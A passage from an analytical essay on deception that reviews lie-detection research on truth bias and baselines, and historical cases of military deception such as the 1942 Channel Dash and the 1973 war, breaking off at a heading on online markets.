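People perform poorly when researchers ask them to tell lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 research reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 short messages from 16 different strangers. On average, judges were right 54 per cent of the time, correctly classifying about 61 per cent of truths and 48 per cent of lies. No group did better than 73 per cent overall.

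The judges called 61.3 per cent of truths honest, but also 52.5 per cent of lies, so a verdict of "honest" was only 1.17 times as likely for a truth as for a lie. Such weak judgments should barely change anyone's mind. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that a statement was honest should become about 91 per cent sure after hearing that a typical judge believed it, and 88 per cent sure after hearing that the judge did not.

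People may be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as a liar's supposed reluctance to make eye contact, or because there are few good signs to find. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond compared these explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), using four meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of earlier studies. They found that people rely more on the better signs than on the worse ones, whatever they say they are looking for, so the main problem is that liars show few clear signs of lying.

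Levine suggests that people beat chance only because a few liars are very bad at lying. Bond and DePaulo's figures can be used to estimate roughly how few. If most liars looked exactly as honest as truthful people, judges would catch 38.7 per cent of their lies, the same share as the truths they wrongly reject. If one liar in seven was so transparent that everyone caught them, that would be enough to raise the overall share of lies caught to 48 per cent.

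The rest of the variation between speakers has little to do with honesty. Some people seem sincere whether or not they are lying, and others seem evasive even when telling the truth. Judges tend to agree about who looks honest, so a second opinion based on the same impression adds little.

### Why accuracy depends on the mix of messages

Levine and his colleagues call the gap between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies the veracity effect. It follows from truth bias, since a judge who believes most messages will be right about most truths and wrong about many lies. Hee Sun Park and Levine turned it into a formula in 2001. If p is the share of messages that are true, then

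overall accuracy = p × accuracy on truths + (1 − p) × accuracy on lies

Suppose an observer recognizes 70 per cent of truths and 40 per cent of lies. With equal numbers of each, the observer is right 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 per cent of the time. If nine messages in ten are true, accuracy rises to 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67 per cent, even though the observer is no better at spotting lies.

| Share of messages that are true | Observer's accuracy | Lies the observer misses | Accuracy of believing everything |
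|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 67% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 69.7% | 60% | 99% |

Most laboratory studies use the even split of truths and lies in the top row. Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's data, 343 judged equal numbers of each. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines those data using truth-default theory, with particular attention to this split. According to the formula, if nine messages in ten were true and the judges' accuracy on truths and lies stayed the same, they would be right about 60 per cent of the time. The familiar figure of 54 per cent therefore describes the usual experiment better than it describes daily life. A judge inclined to suspect lies would do worse as honesty became more common. So would a language model like the one in an experiment reported by MSUToday (2025), which correctly identified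 85.8 per cent of lies but only 19.5 per cent of truths.

The last column of the table shows why a high accuracy score can be too reassuring. When 99 per cent of messages are true, an observer who believes every message scores 99 per cent but misses every lie. The same observer scores 95 per cent against an adviser who tells nineteen truths and then one ruinous lie. A strategic agent can raise observers' accuracy by telling more truths before the lie that matters.

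### An informed guess instead of a default

In *ALIED*, the psychologist Chris Street (2015) describes people as adaptive lie detectors who make the best guess they can from poor information, and rejects the idea that they believe by default. Some of this information concerns the particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail in a story. The rest is more general, and includes how often people lie in similar situations. The less people can learn from the statement itself, the more weight they put on the general information. They usually guess that a statement is true because statements usually are, so the theory predicts that they will lean towards disbelief where they expect lies.

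In *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015) tested this with 80 participants and an invented study of a trivia game. All the players had supposedly denied cheating, some of them falsely. Participants first learned how well four behaviours, such as a higher-pitched voice, indicated whether a player was telling the truth. One behaviour might accompany the truth 80 per cent of the time, while another did so only 50 per cent of the time and was therefore useless as a sign. The experimenters then told half the participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat, and told the other half that it was very hard, so most players must have cheated and lied.

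When the behaviour was useless as a sign, participants who thought the game was easy believed 67 per cent of the denials, and those who thought it was hard believed 41 per cent. The difference shrank as the behaviour became more informative.

An observer using Bayes' rule would show a similar pattern. Suppose 60 per cent of players are honest in one setting and 40 per cent in another. With no other evidence, a denial is 20 percentage points more likely to be true in the first setting. If the player also shows a sign that is four times as common among truthful players as among liars, the chances rise to 86 and 73 per cent, and the difference shrinks to 13 points. In the Association for Psychological Science's *First Person*, Street describes his account as Bayesian in principle and gives security camera footage as an example of reliable evidence about a particular statement.

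The participants used the information about the game to adjust their answers in the right direction, but they did not get the full benefit from it. Those who thought the game was hard estimated on average that 58.5 per cent of players had cheated. Someone who believes this and has no useful clue to go on will be right most often by answering "lie" every time, but these participants answered "lie" only 59 per cent of the time.

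### What could separate the two accounts

Levine can count a hint that most players lied as a trigger, so disbelief in a dishonest setting does not settle the matter. Street objects that the list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that leads to a judgment of "lie" can be called a trigger afterwards. He also points to experiments in which people who expected lies disbelieved statements as quickly and easily as others believed them, which is hard to explain if disbelief always takes extra work. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, often lean towards disbelief, though Levine writes that he has never found this in his own data.

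In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street (2024) compare their theories and agree that the two make many of the same predictions about behaviour but describe different processes. Street holds that people reach both belief and disbelief by weighing evidence, whereas Levine holds that only disbelief needs a trigger.

Small differences in how common lies are might distinguish Street's account from Levine's better than extreme ones. If people learned that lies made up 10 per cent of messages in one place and 20 per cent in another, Street's account implies that they should believe messages in the second place somewhat less. Levine's implies that they should go on believing messages in both places until something made them suspicious. Asking people whether they believe a message brings deception to mind, so the experimenter would have to measure belief another way, perhaps by watching whether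 people acted on the message.

Park and Levine's formula offers another way to test whether people adjust to how common honesty is. Levine reports that accuracy rises in a straight line as the share of true messages grows. This requires that people's success at recognizing truths, and their poorer success at recognizing lies, stay the same whatever that share is. If people learned that honesty was common and adjusted, as Street would expect, they would believe more of the true messages and more of the lies, and accuracy would not follow a straight line. But a straight line is evidence against Street's view only if the participants had some way of knowing how many of the messages were true.

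Street and Levine explain the effect of a track record differently. For Street, the belief that "Wayne rarely lies" is an example of general information, and it helps people most when Wayne's latest statement offers no other clues. In Levine's truth-default theory, a good record helps a deceiver mainly by giving observers no reason to become suspicious. Under both accounts, observers will probably believe a well-told lie from someone with a clean record. Street's account suggests correcting this by telling observers how often people with such records cheat when the stakes are high, while Levine's suggests giving them a specific reason to stop and think.

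### What a warning changes

Warning people about deception makes them less trusting but not much more accurate. In an experiment published in 1990 as *When Lovers Become Leery*, McCornack and Levine made some participants more suspicious than others, but even the most suspicious still judged most messages honest. Levine recalls in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that he first blamed this bias toward belief on lazy thinking and only later came to see it as useful.

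Rachel Kim and Levine found in 2011 that suspicion makes people better at recognizing lies but worse at recognizing truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. Similarly, in Bond and DePaulo's data, groups of judges who caught more lies also tended to reject more truths, so the differences between groups came largely from suspicion rather than skill.

Suppose a warning changes the earlier observer's accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent on truths and from 40 to 50 per cent on lies. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy stays at 55 per cent. If nine messages in ten are true, overall accuracy falls from 67 to 59 per cent, because the observer wrongly doubts nine more truths for every extra lie caught. The warning is then worthwhile if missing a lie does more than nine times as much harm as doubting a truth, which is unlikely for a £20 loan but may well be true for a £2,000 one.

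In 2020, Marielle Stel and colleagues reported a more harmful effect of distrust. Their distrustful participants judged truthful people to be more deceitful than liars, which the researchers attributed partly to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this explanation because fidgeting and looking away are nearly useless as signs of lying, so relying on them should push accuracy towards chance, not far below it. He suspects such results depend on which speakers a study includes. A study with only a few speakers could easily contain several awkward but honest people and several smooth liars.

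A specific motive can be a better reason for suspicion than a general warning. In three experiments by Levine and his colleagues, people believed almost all confessions but were more doubtful of denials, since a guilty person has an obvious reason to deny and an innocent one has little reason to confess. Street cites another experiment in which judges who knew the motive behind each statement were almost always right. In that experiment, knowing the motive was enough to tell whether a statement was true, but this is seldom so elsewhere, since honest and dishonest borrowers, for example, both want the £2,000.

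### Trusting people and trusting one person

Believing that people are generally honest is different from believing that a particular person is. The general belief gives a stranger as much credibility as a friend. Belief in a particular person's honesty may come from their track record, but it may also come from affection or familiarity, which are not in themselves evidence of honesty.

In 1986, McCornack and Parks studied lie detection in couples. They proposed that as partners grow closer, they become more confident that they can tell when the other is lying, and that this confidence makes them readier to presume honesty, so they miss more lies. Partners know more about each other than strangers would, but on this account they use that knowledge to justify believing each other rather than to check what they are told.

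Their model does not imply that close partners are wrong to trust each other. If a partner lies once in a hundred statements, someone who believes every statement will be right 99 per cent of the time, and regularly checking could damage the relationship. Whether partners trust each other too much depends on how often they lie about things that matter, which a laboratory experiment cannot measure when the researchers tell people when to lie.

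Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge and the speaker already knew each other, so the figure of 54 per cent applies to strangers. In some of the studies they included, however, judges had some earlier exposure to a speaker or judged the same person many times. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Bond and DePaulo estimated that judges believed 61.9 per cent of messages from these speakers, compared with 55.3 per cent from others. Accuracy was also slightly higher, at 54.6 per cent compared with 53.1 per cent.

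Together, these two changes suggest that people can become more accurate about someone overall while also becoming easier for that person to deceive. If both sets of figures describe judges who saw equal numbers of truths and lies, familiarity raised accuracy on truths from about 58 to 66 per cent but lowered accuracy on lies from about 48 to 43 per cent. The calculation is approximate because the figures come from partly different studies.

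Bond and DePaulo think people are reluctant to imply that someone familiar is a liar. They argue that people excuse their own lies as practical necessities but treat other people's as signs of bad character. Calling a statement a lie then means accusing the speaker of being a liar, which is harder to do to a colleague than to someone seen only on video.

The borrower and his colleague had a working relationship. *Electronic Deception* notes that research has largely ignored such relationships, in which people know each other well without being close, and has concentrated on strangers and couples. A colleague may have years of observations to draw on and little emotional reason to ignore them, which could make colleagues better judges than lovers. But colleagues may have seen each other only at work, and the experiments on couples and strangers do not show how they would judge a large private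 request.

### Comparing people with themselves

If some honest people always seem nervous, it makes sense to compare each person with their own usual behaviour. Interviewers call a sample of that behaviour a baseline. The Daily Journal's *The hidden value of small talk*, an article for lawyers, advises establishing a baseline through relaxed conversation before asking difficult questions, then looking for changes such as faster speech, longer pauses or exaggerated hand movements.

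Some evidence suggests that a baseline helps. In 21 experimental comparisons, Bond and DePaulo found that people who had previously seen a speaker were right 55.9 per cent of the time, compared with 52.3 per cent for people who had not. The comparisons included several kinds of earlier exposure, so they do not show how much small talk alone helps.

Small talk is a weak baseline because moving from the weather to a missing laptop changes the topic, raises the stakes and implies an accusation, and an innocent person will probably react to these changes too. Suppose that 80 per cent of liars and 70 per cent of truthful people become more restless when the real questions begin. The change then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. In *Drop the Small Talk When Establishing Baseline Behaviour in Interviews*, Ewens, Vrij and colleagues (2014) compared how interviewees behaved before and during an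 investigative interview, and advised against using small talk as a baseline.

Researchers including Aldert Vrij, Letizia Caso and Nicola Palena have recommended comparing a doubtful statement with a truthful one made under similar conditions. For example, a theft suspect might describe what he did on Tuesday. Cameras confirm his account of the morning, but the theft happened in the afternoon. The interviewer can compare how he talks about the two halves of the day, since the topic, the stakes and the questioner are the same for both. If 40 per cent of liars and 20 per cent of truthful people changed noticeably between the halves, the change would be twice as common among liars, a likelihood ratio of 2. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a less common change can be better evidence than a more common one if honest people seldom show it.

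Even a well-matched baseline cannot show why someone's behaviour changed. A suspect may behave differently when describing the afternoon of a theft because he knows the theft happened then and worries about being blamed, because he remembers the afternoon less well, or because he spent it doing something embarrassing but legal. High stakes can also make honest people look dishonest. An honest borrower who badly needs £2,000 may look more anxious than he ever did when asking for £20. In the silent-video studies that Bond and DePaulo compared, observers judged 54 per cent of speakers truthful when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, and 47 per cent when they did.

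A liar may show no change between true and false statements. In experiments that gave some speakers time to prepare, observers found prepared speakers somewhat more believable and had slightly more trouble telling their lies from their truths. The effects were small, and comparisons between studies gave less consistent results. Liars who mix true and false details also often try to make both sound equally full and clear. If they succeed, they remove the difference an interviewer is looking for. Asking observers to compare the parts of such a statement does not necessarily make them more accurate.

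A liar who expects the interviewer to compare their behavior with a baseline can also manipulate that baseline. If they fidget and hesitate during the small talk, they will show no increase when they start lying. This resembles conditioning, because the interviewer learns to treat the warning signs as normal. It also takes less skill than hiding nervousness while lying.

### Checking the statement instead of the speaker

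People outside the laboratory rarely catch a lie by watching the liar. When Park, Levine and colleagues asked people in 2002 how they had discovered lies, they usually answered that the liar had confessed or that other evidence had come to light, often long afterwards. Laboratory judges have neither a confession nor other evidence, so their low scores show how little people can learn from a stranger's manner in under a minute. The scores don't measure how well people can detect lies when they have time and can make inquiries.

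Questions help observers detect lies only if the answers can reveal something. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which seeing someone questioned makes observers more likely to believe that person but no more accurate. A lender who asks what the money is for, and accepts any answer, might become more confident for no good reason. In another study, Levine and colleagues let experts question possible cheaters however they liked, and the experts were right more than 90 per cent of the time. They succeeded by drawing out useful information, not by watching for signs of nerves.

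Even these experts needed a past act to ask about. The cheaters had already cheated, so they had facts to conceal. Checking the borrower's ten repayments would only have confirmed his honesty. But by the time he asked for £2,000, his colleague could have checked other things, such as whether he had given up his flat or handed in his notice.

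## Historical cases from war and espionage

Intelligence services can check facts and make inquiries, which is how people outside the laboratory usually discover lies, and they know the other side wants to mislead them. Even so, attackers have often surprised defenders who had plenty of warning. Some attackers first got the defender used to harmless versions of the same event, and others relied on a belief the defender already held.

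### The escape from Brest

In early 1942, three large German warships, the Scharnhorst, the Gneisenau and the Prinz Eugen, lay in the French port of Brest, where British bombers attacked them repeatedly. Hitler ordered them home through the English Channel, past Britain's coastal radar. A sudden burst of radar jamming would have warned the British. According to *‘Executive Fuller!’*, a study by the RAF officer Byford, the head of Luftwaffe communications therefore gradually lengthened and strengthened the jamming over two weeks. The British operators got used to it, and watch officers who found it suspicious gained a reputation as scaremongers.

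Accounts disagree about this apparently clear case of conditioning. The RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022) also describes weak jamming that grew slowly from early February. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* says it grew over three days. German documents quoted in *Unternehmen Cerberus* fit both versions badly. On 5 February, the German naval command in the west wrote that the British recognised every use of jamming at once. It wanted the jamming to start abruptly on the day of the operation, when the ships were off Fécamp in Normandy, unless the British spotted them sooner. The next day, the Luftwaffe agreed to this plan for the Dover Straits.

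The Luftwaffe may still have run its own gradual programme that these letters do not mention, and the British could have noticed the jamming every time without becoming alarmed. But the naval letter dates from the week before the escape, while Byford's source for the scaremongers is a book published in 1975, so the gradual build-up is less certain than its fame suggests.

Even if conditioning worked as Byford describes, it explains only part of the surprise. The ships left Brest at 21.15 on 11 February and came within range of the coastal radar at about 8.00 the next morning. In between, the British relied mainly on three patrol lines flown by radar-equipped aircraft, and all three failed. A German night fighter damaged the aircraft on the first line. One replacement had a blown fuse in its radar, and the next would not start because of a damp spark plug. On the second line the radar broke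 down, and nobody sent another aircraft. The aircraft on the third line went home early because its station commander feared fog. Coastal Command did not tell the navy or the other RAF commands about the gaps, so they assumed the ships were still in harbour.

The British were also wrong about the timing. On 3 February, the Admiralty had correctly forecast that the ships would soon come up the Channel, but it expected them to pass in darkness. The Germans chose to leave Brest in the dark and go through the Straits by day. They had also tried to mislead the British about the route by spreading rumours of a voyage to the South Atlantic and loading oil barrels marked for use in the tropics. The Admiralty's forecast suggests that this deception had little effect, and that the Germans gained more from Britain's own mistake about the timing.

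British readiness also declined, though not because of any German trick. After the Admiralty's forecast, the RAF held 300 bombers at two hours' notice, which meant suspending major raids on Germany. The acting head of Bomber Command preferred those raids, and he soon withdrew 200 of the bombers and put the rest on four hours' notice without telling the other commands. When the order to attack came towards noon on 12 February, the first bombers needed three more hours to get ready.

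A new radar set near Dover still gave a clear picture despite the jamming, and it showed something moving at 25 knots. As the RAF tells it, Squadron Leader Bill Igoe reasoned that this was far too slow for aircraft and too fast for a freighter convoy, but about right for the battleships. He warned his headquarters and sent two Spitfires to look. The speed had a very high likelihood ratio for warships over aircraft, because warships would often move at 25 knots and aircraft could not. Igoe's colleagues had fitted the same evidence into a familiar category, aircraft on air-sea rescue work.

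### Alarms that nothing follows

In the summer of 1943, small groups of RAF Mosquitos, fast light bombers, flew to Berlin night after night on a route that passed near Peenemünde, the German rocket research station on the Baltic coast. People at the station got used to hearing sirens without being bombed. On the night of 17 August, almost 600 heavy bombers took the same route and attacked Peenemünde. Eight Mosquitos flew on to Berlin and dropped flares, as if marking targets for a large force, and many German night fighters gathered over the capital. Some reached Peenemünde in time to attack the last wave, and the British lost 40 bombers.

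The earlier flights probably slowed the reaction on the ground and gave the air defences a ready explanation for aircraft heading that way. But Berlin was also the most obvious target in that direction, and the flares pointed to it, so the night fighters might have gone there even if no Mosquito had flown the route before.

Conditioning dulls the reaction to the event itself, whereas in the cry-wolf effect people lose belief in warnings after earlier ones have proved false. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, explains how a deceiver might use the cry-wolf effect against officers who watch for an attack. These officers tend to overestimate the probability of an attack because they have trained for it and can easily imagine it, so they are usually hard to lull. If the deceiver provokes several false alerts, the officers can remember those as easily as they can imagine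 the attack.

According to Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, the British threatened invasions elsewhere in the Mediterranean before the Allied landing in Sicily in 1943, then twice pretended to have postponed them. Later German testimony suggests that the Germans were confused about both the place and the date. Daniel and Herbig distinguish deceptions that leave the target unsure from deceptions that make it confident of one wrong answer. The false postponements belong to the first kind, while successful conditioning usually leaves the target confident that nothing will happen.

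The best-known modern example is the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel on 6 October 1973. Egypt had repeatedly held exercises near the Suez Canal, calling up reservists and then sending them home. In the spring of 1973, Israel saw signs of an attack and raised its readiness at considerable expense, although its head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. No attack came, which strengthened his authority. Egypt gathered troops at the canal again in the autumn and used what it described as another exercise to hide its final preparations for crossing. Israeli military intelligence again judged war unlikely.

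Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later said the spring alarm was part of his deception plan. Some historians think he seriously considered attacking then but postponed it. The effect on Israel would have been much the same either way, but unless Sadat staged the alarm, it isn't evidence that a deceiver can plan the cry-wolf effect months ahead.

It can be reasonable to lose some faith in warnings that keep proving false. Suppose a defender thinks its warnings are equally likely to be good, with an attack following half of them, or poor, with an attack following one in twenty. The chance of an attack after the first warning is 27.5 per cent. After three false warnings in a row, the chance of an attack after the next one falls to about 11 per cent. A call-up that prevents the whole loss is then still worthwhile if the loss from an attack on an unprepared army would be more than about nine times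 the cost of the call-up. The Israeli government had to make this kind of judgment knowing what it had spent in the spring.

The calculation goes wrong if the enemy controls the false alarms. A report that troops are gathering at the canal is correct each time, whether or not they attack. But five peaceful exercises, like the borrower's small repayments, provide little evidence about what comes next if the enemy has always meant to attack on the sixth.

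### Beliefs that the deceiver did not have to create

*Deception Maxims* (1980), a research paper prepared for the CIA, uses the name Magruder's principle for the idea that it is easier to maintain an opponent's belief than to change it. The escape from Brest fits this principle well, since the British kept believing the ships would pass at night and did not accept the story about the tropics.

Observers base some of their expectations on an opponent's past behaviour. By June 1944, German commanders had concluded from earlier Allied landings and exercises that an invasion would need a spell of good weather. On 5 June the Channel was stormy. Field Marshal Rommel had gone home to Germany, several other commanders were leaving for a war game in Rennes, and the German navy kept its patrol boats in harbour. Allied forecasters, who had more weather reports from the Atlantic, had predicted that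 the storm would ease briefly, and the Allies landed on the morning of 6 June.

The record was less regular than it seemed, because the landing in Sicily had followed a day of high winds. The Germans were still right that rough seas make a landing less likely, so they had reason to relax somewhat. They erred partly because they treated a practical difficulty as a fixed rule, and partly because they did not know what the Allied forecasters knew.

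The timing of D-Day contributed to the surprise, but it was hardly deception. General Eisenhower had planned to invade on 5 June and waited a day because of the storm. The Allies chose the day for its tides, moonlight and forecast, whereas the accountant who copied client files picked a moment that exploited what others assumed. The Allies' earlier landings in good weather had not been meant to mislead anyone either.

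The Allies worked hard to mislead the Germans into thinking that the Normandy landing would precede a larger one near Calais, where the Channel crossing is shortest. Daniel and Herbig describe how the Allies simulated troop concentrations in south-east England and supported the story with agents' reports, rumours and bombing. Strong German forces stayed around Calais for six weeks after the landing.

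In 1941, Germany exploited Stalin's belief that it would not attack the Soviet Union without first issuing an ultimatum. It explained the troops on the border as part of an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. Barton Whaley, a historian of deception whom Daniel and Herbig quote, wrote that expecting an ultimatum left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong." An observer who expects an attack to begin with a particular step can be reassured by its absence, even though the attacker may skip that step.

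These cases support Magruder's principle better than a general claim about over-trust in past behaviour. German expectations about Calais came mainly from geography, and an observer who ignored the Allies' record might have shared them. The weather and canal-exercise cases are closer to the example of the borrower's ten repayments, because observers predicted what the other side would do from what it had usually done.

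### Captured radios and a spy nobody would doubt

An enemy can also take over a source that its target already trusts. The Red Orchestra was a network of Soviet spies in western Europe that reported to Moscow by radio. From 1942, German counter-intelligence captured several of its operators and radio sets and went on transmitting in their names. The operators had built a good record through honest reporting, and that record now helped the Germans, who only had to keep to the old codes and schedules.

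To keep Moscow's trust, the Germans had to send some true reports, which military commanders grew reluctant to release. In Axelrod's model, giving up such information is part of the loss from waiting. It is uncertain how far the deception succeeded. Leopold Trepper, a leader of the network, worked with the Germans after his arrest and escaped in 1943. He later said he had managed to warn Moscow. If he had, Moscow could have read the messages as evidence of what the Germans wanted it to believe.

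This deception differs from the borrower's. His colleague knew who was asking for the £2,000 but misjudged what he would do. An officer in Moscow might have known exactly how a loyal operator behaved and still have been deceived, because a loyal operator was no longer sending the messages. The officer needed evidence about who controlled the radio, which closer study of the operator's character would not have provided.

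Sometimes such evidence has no effect. Britain captured German agents during the war and used them to send false reports. Heuer retells a case from J. C. Masterman's history of this work, in which the British tried to expose one agent so that the Germans would trust the others more. However blatant the agent's behaviour became, the Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides.

Heuer takes this as an extreme example of people explaining away evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Self-interest may also have played a part, since an intelligence officer who admits that his agent has been working for the enemy is admitting that his past reports were wrong. Heuer notes that analysts and their organisations acquire an interest in defending a judgment once they have put it in writing. The British effort shows that the belief survived strong contrary evidence, but not whether habits of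 thought or fear for careers sustained it.

### How contrary evidence loses its force

Heuer bases his explanation on psychology experiments, mostly with people who were not intelligence officers. The less clear evidence is, the more people's expectations affect how they see it, and intelligence analysts mostly work with unclear evidence. They also start work on a crisis early, while the situation is still confused. In one experiment, people who had first seen a badly blurred picture found it harder to recognise even after it became sharper. An analyst who has followed a crisis from the beginning may therefore interpret today's evidence less well than someone new to the crisis.

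Analysts also receive information in small pieces, and no single piece may be enough to change their minds. Heuer cites the American intelligence community's review of its own performance before the 1973 war. Analysts told the reviewers that they had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and had not examined the accumulated evidence as a whole.

In an invented example, an analyst starts by thinking that peace is 20 times as likely as an attack. Ten independent reports then arrive, each 1.5 times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if one is not. Any one of them would raise the probability of an attack only from about 5 to 7 per cent, so it would be easy to dismiss. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and raise the probability to 74 per cent. An analyst who explains away each report before the next one arrives will stay near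 5 per cent.

However, if Egypt would move the same troops and bridging equipment to the canal for an exercise, reports of those movements are hardly evidence of an attack, no matter how many there are. An analyst who weighed all the reports together would still need a sign that would not appear in an exercise. Heuer's account best explains cases where such signs existed and analysts discounted them.

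Heuer reports experiments in which extra information made people much more confident in their judgments but generally no more accurate, because they interpreted it to fit what they already thought.

Beliefs can even outlast the evidence that produced them. In one experiment, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and the researchers gave them scores unrelated to their answers. After learning that the scores were false, participants given high scores still rated their own ability higher than those given low scores did. Heuer infers that a double agent's false reports may keep influencing people after they learn of the deception.

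Being on guard for deception does not solve the problem. Heuer argues that a suspicious analyst doubts all the evidence and so falls back on preconceptions. The analyst then tends to reject the reports that fit those preconceptions worst, which may be the only true ones. Warnings also did little to improve accuracy in the experiments on lie detection.

Suspicion can also lead observers to see deception where there is none. When Sadat announced in November 1977 that he would visit Jerusalem, Israeli military intelligence thought the visit was probably a cover for another attack. He came, and Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979. The memory of Egypt's deception in 1973 seems to have made the analysts distrust a sincere act. Heuer adds that historians are less likely to study such mistakes than successful deceptions, so nobody knows how common they are.

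Heuer's explanation has the advantage of covering both kinds of error, but it can also explain either one after the fact. A missed attack can be blamed on analysts interpreting warnings to fit their preconceptions, and a false alarm on overly vivid memories of past deceptions. Predicting which mistake an analyst will make would require knowing beforehand what the analyst believed and which past events came most easily to mind.

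### Counting surprises

*Deception Maxims* uses data that Whaley collected on 232 military engagements between 1914 and 1973. They allow a comparison that single stories cannot provide.

| Engagements | How often surprise followed |
|---|---|
| Deception keyed to the victim's preconceptions | 106 of 110 (96%) |
| Other deception | 17 of 21 (81%) |
| Earlier false alerts | 92% |
| No earlier false alerts | 67% |

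The first two rows are consistent with Magruder's principle, but they include only eight cases in which deception failed to produce surprise, four in each group. If the two kinds of deception worked equally well and the cases were independent, a difference this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. If two of the failures in the smaller group had been successes, its success rate would have been 90 per cent.

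The figures also show that deceptions that went against the victim's beliefs usually worked. Planners may have attempted them only when they had unusually good means of persuasion, and otherwise reinforced what the victim already believed. In that case, the comparison understates how much harder it is to change a mind. Researchers who already knew about a surprise may also have found it easier to identify a preconception behind it, which would make the comparison overstate the difficulty.

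The selection of cases is a more serious problem. The data leave out operations that never led to battle, including those the attacker called off after the defender saw through the deception. Whaley also chose the tactical cases (smaller battles) for convenience, so the percentages do not estimate how often deception works in war generally.

Operations that were called off, and so are missing from the record, could even reverse the comparison for false alerts. In an invented example, attackers plan 100 attacks on defenders who have had false alerts and 100 on defenders who have not. In the first group, the defenders' watchfulness makes the attacker give up 40 times, and 55 of the remaining 60 attacks achieve surprise. In the second, the attacker gives up only 10 times, and 60 of the remaining 90 attacks achieve surprise. A historian who counts only the attacks that took place finds surprise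 in 92 per cent of the first group and 67 per cent of the second. But of each 100 planned attacks, 55 achieve surprise in the first group and 60 in the second, so the false alerts help the defenders slightly. The percentages in the historical record cannot rule out a pattern like this.

The percentages also do not measure how well deliberate false alarms work, because deceivers seldom planned the false alerts in the data. Most came from rumours, real preparations that were postponed, or nervous observers. False alerts may also have been more common in long crises, when attackers had more time to prepare a surprise. The difference between 92 and 67 per cent is a good reason to look for a cry-wolf effect, but it does not show how large any such effect is.

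Heuer cites an earlier study by Whaley of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception from 1914 to 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases where someone tried it, and 79 per cent of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. The victim received some warning in every case. The two studies are by the same historian and cover much of the same period, so they don't independently confirm each other.

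The earlier study also compares ten cases in which detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five sets of fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fakes. The enemy therefore judged correctly in only one case of ten, and guessing by coin toss would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

Again, the missing cases may explain part of this. An attacker who learns that the enemy has obtained and believed the real plans will often change them or cancel the attack, so the episode may never enter a list of surprises. But fake plans also have an advantage, since their makers can design them to match what the enemy expects, while a genuine plan may look implausible because the attacker chose it to be unexpected.

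Surprise is also only a means to an end. Daniel and Herbig argue that deception should count as a success only if the deceiver benefits from what the target does. A table of surprises would record the German ships' return home as a victory for deception, but Byford calls the operation a tactical success and a strategic failure, because the ships had threatened Britain's Atlantic convoys far more from Brest. Two weeks after they returned, bombers damaged the Gneisenau so badly in a German port that she never went back into service.

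### Surprise that nobody could have prevented

Some scholars think that Heuer and others who offer similar explanations expect too much of the victims. In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the signs of an attack are hard to pick out beforehand from a mass of irrelevant or misleading reports, and stand out afterwards because people then know which ones mattered. Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is often ambiguous and measures that reduce one kind of error tend to increase another.

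Arithmetic supports part of this view. Suppose that one crisis in 100 ends in a surprise attack, and that troops gather at the border before every attack but also in 10 of the 99 other crises. An observer who sees the troops should put the chance of an attack at 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Someone who later studies only the attacks will find that troops gathered every time, and may wonder how anyone could have missed the warning. But an observer who said 9 per cent made no error, though it might still have been wise to prepare for an attack.

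Heuer used a similar argument against a proposal by Abraham Ben-Zvi, who had studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war. In each, decision makers trusted a long-held assumption over specific signs of an attack. The Israelis, for example, had assumed that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough airpower to control the skies. Ben-Zvi concluded that decision makers should give specific signs more weight. Heuer thought this might be good advice, but noted that Ben-Zvi had not looked at cases where officials rightly dismissed such signs as bluff or manoeuvres. Following the advice in every case would produce more false alarms, which cost money and might bring on the cry-wolf effect.

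Even if some surprises are unavoidable, not all of them were. The American analysts of 1973 could have reviewed the accumulated evidence, though this might not have changed their conclusion. Coastal Command could have told the navy that its air patrols had failed. To judge whether an observer over-trusted a pattern, a historian has to reconstruct what the observer knew at the time.

Good case reports can show that a deceiver planned to exploit a pattern, if the planning papers survive, and what the victims thought, if they wrote it down before the attack. Because the Admiralty's forecast of 3 February 1942 was written before the event, it is good evidence that the navy expected a night passage. Memoirs such as Sadat's are weaker evidence because the writers know how things turned out and may want credit for planning the outcome.

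The causes of such misjudgments are harder to prove. Fix (2009) points out in *An Analysis of Trust in Deception Operations* that nobody can fully know what the target of a deception was thinking, and that the target may have acted for reasons unrelated to the false story. Heuer likewise admits that it is difficult to show that a particular bias was the main cause of a particular misjudgment. For Brest, the best evidence of conditioning would be a British radar log from early February 1942 in which an operator noted the growing interference and attributed it to something harmless.

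## Records from markets, frauds and online games

Lists of surprise attacks leave out the operations that attackers called off. Online marketplaces and games record the behavior of honest sellers and loyal allies as well as cheats, so researchers can compare how the two groups behaved before the cheating began.

### Sellers who are about to leave

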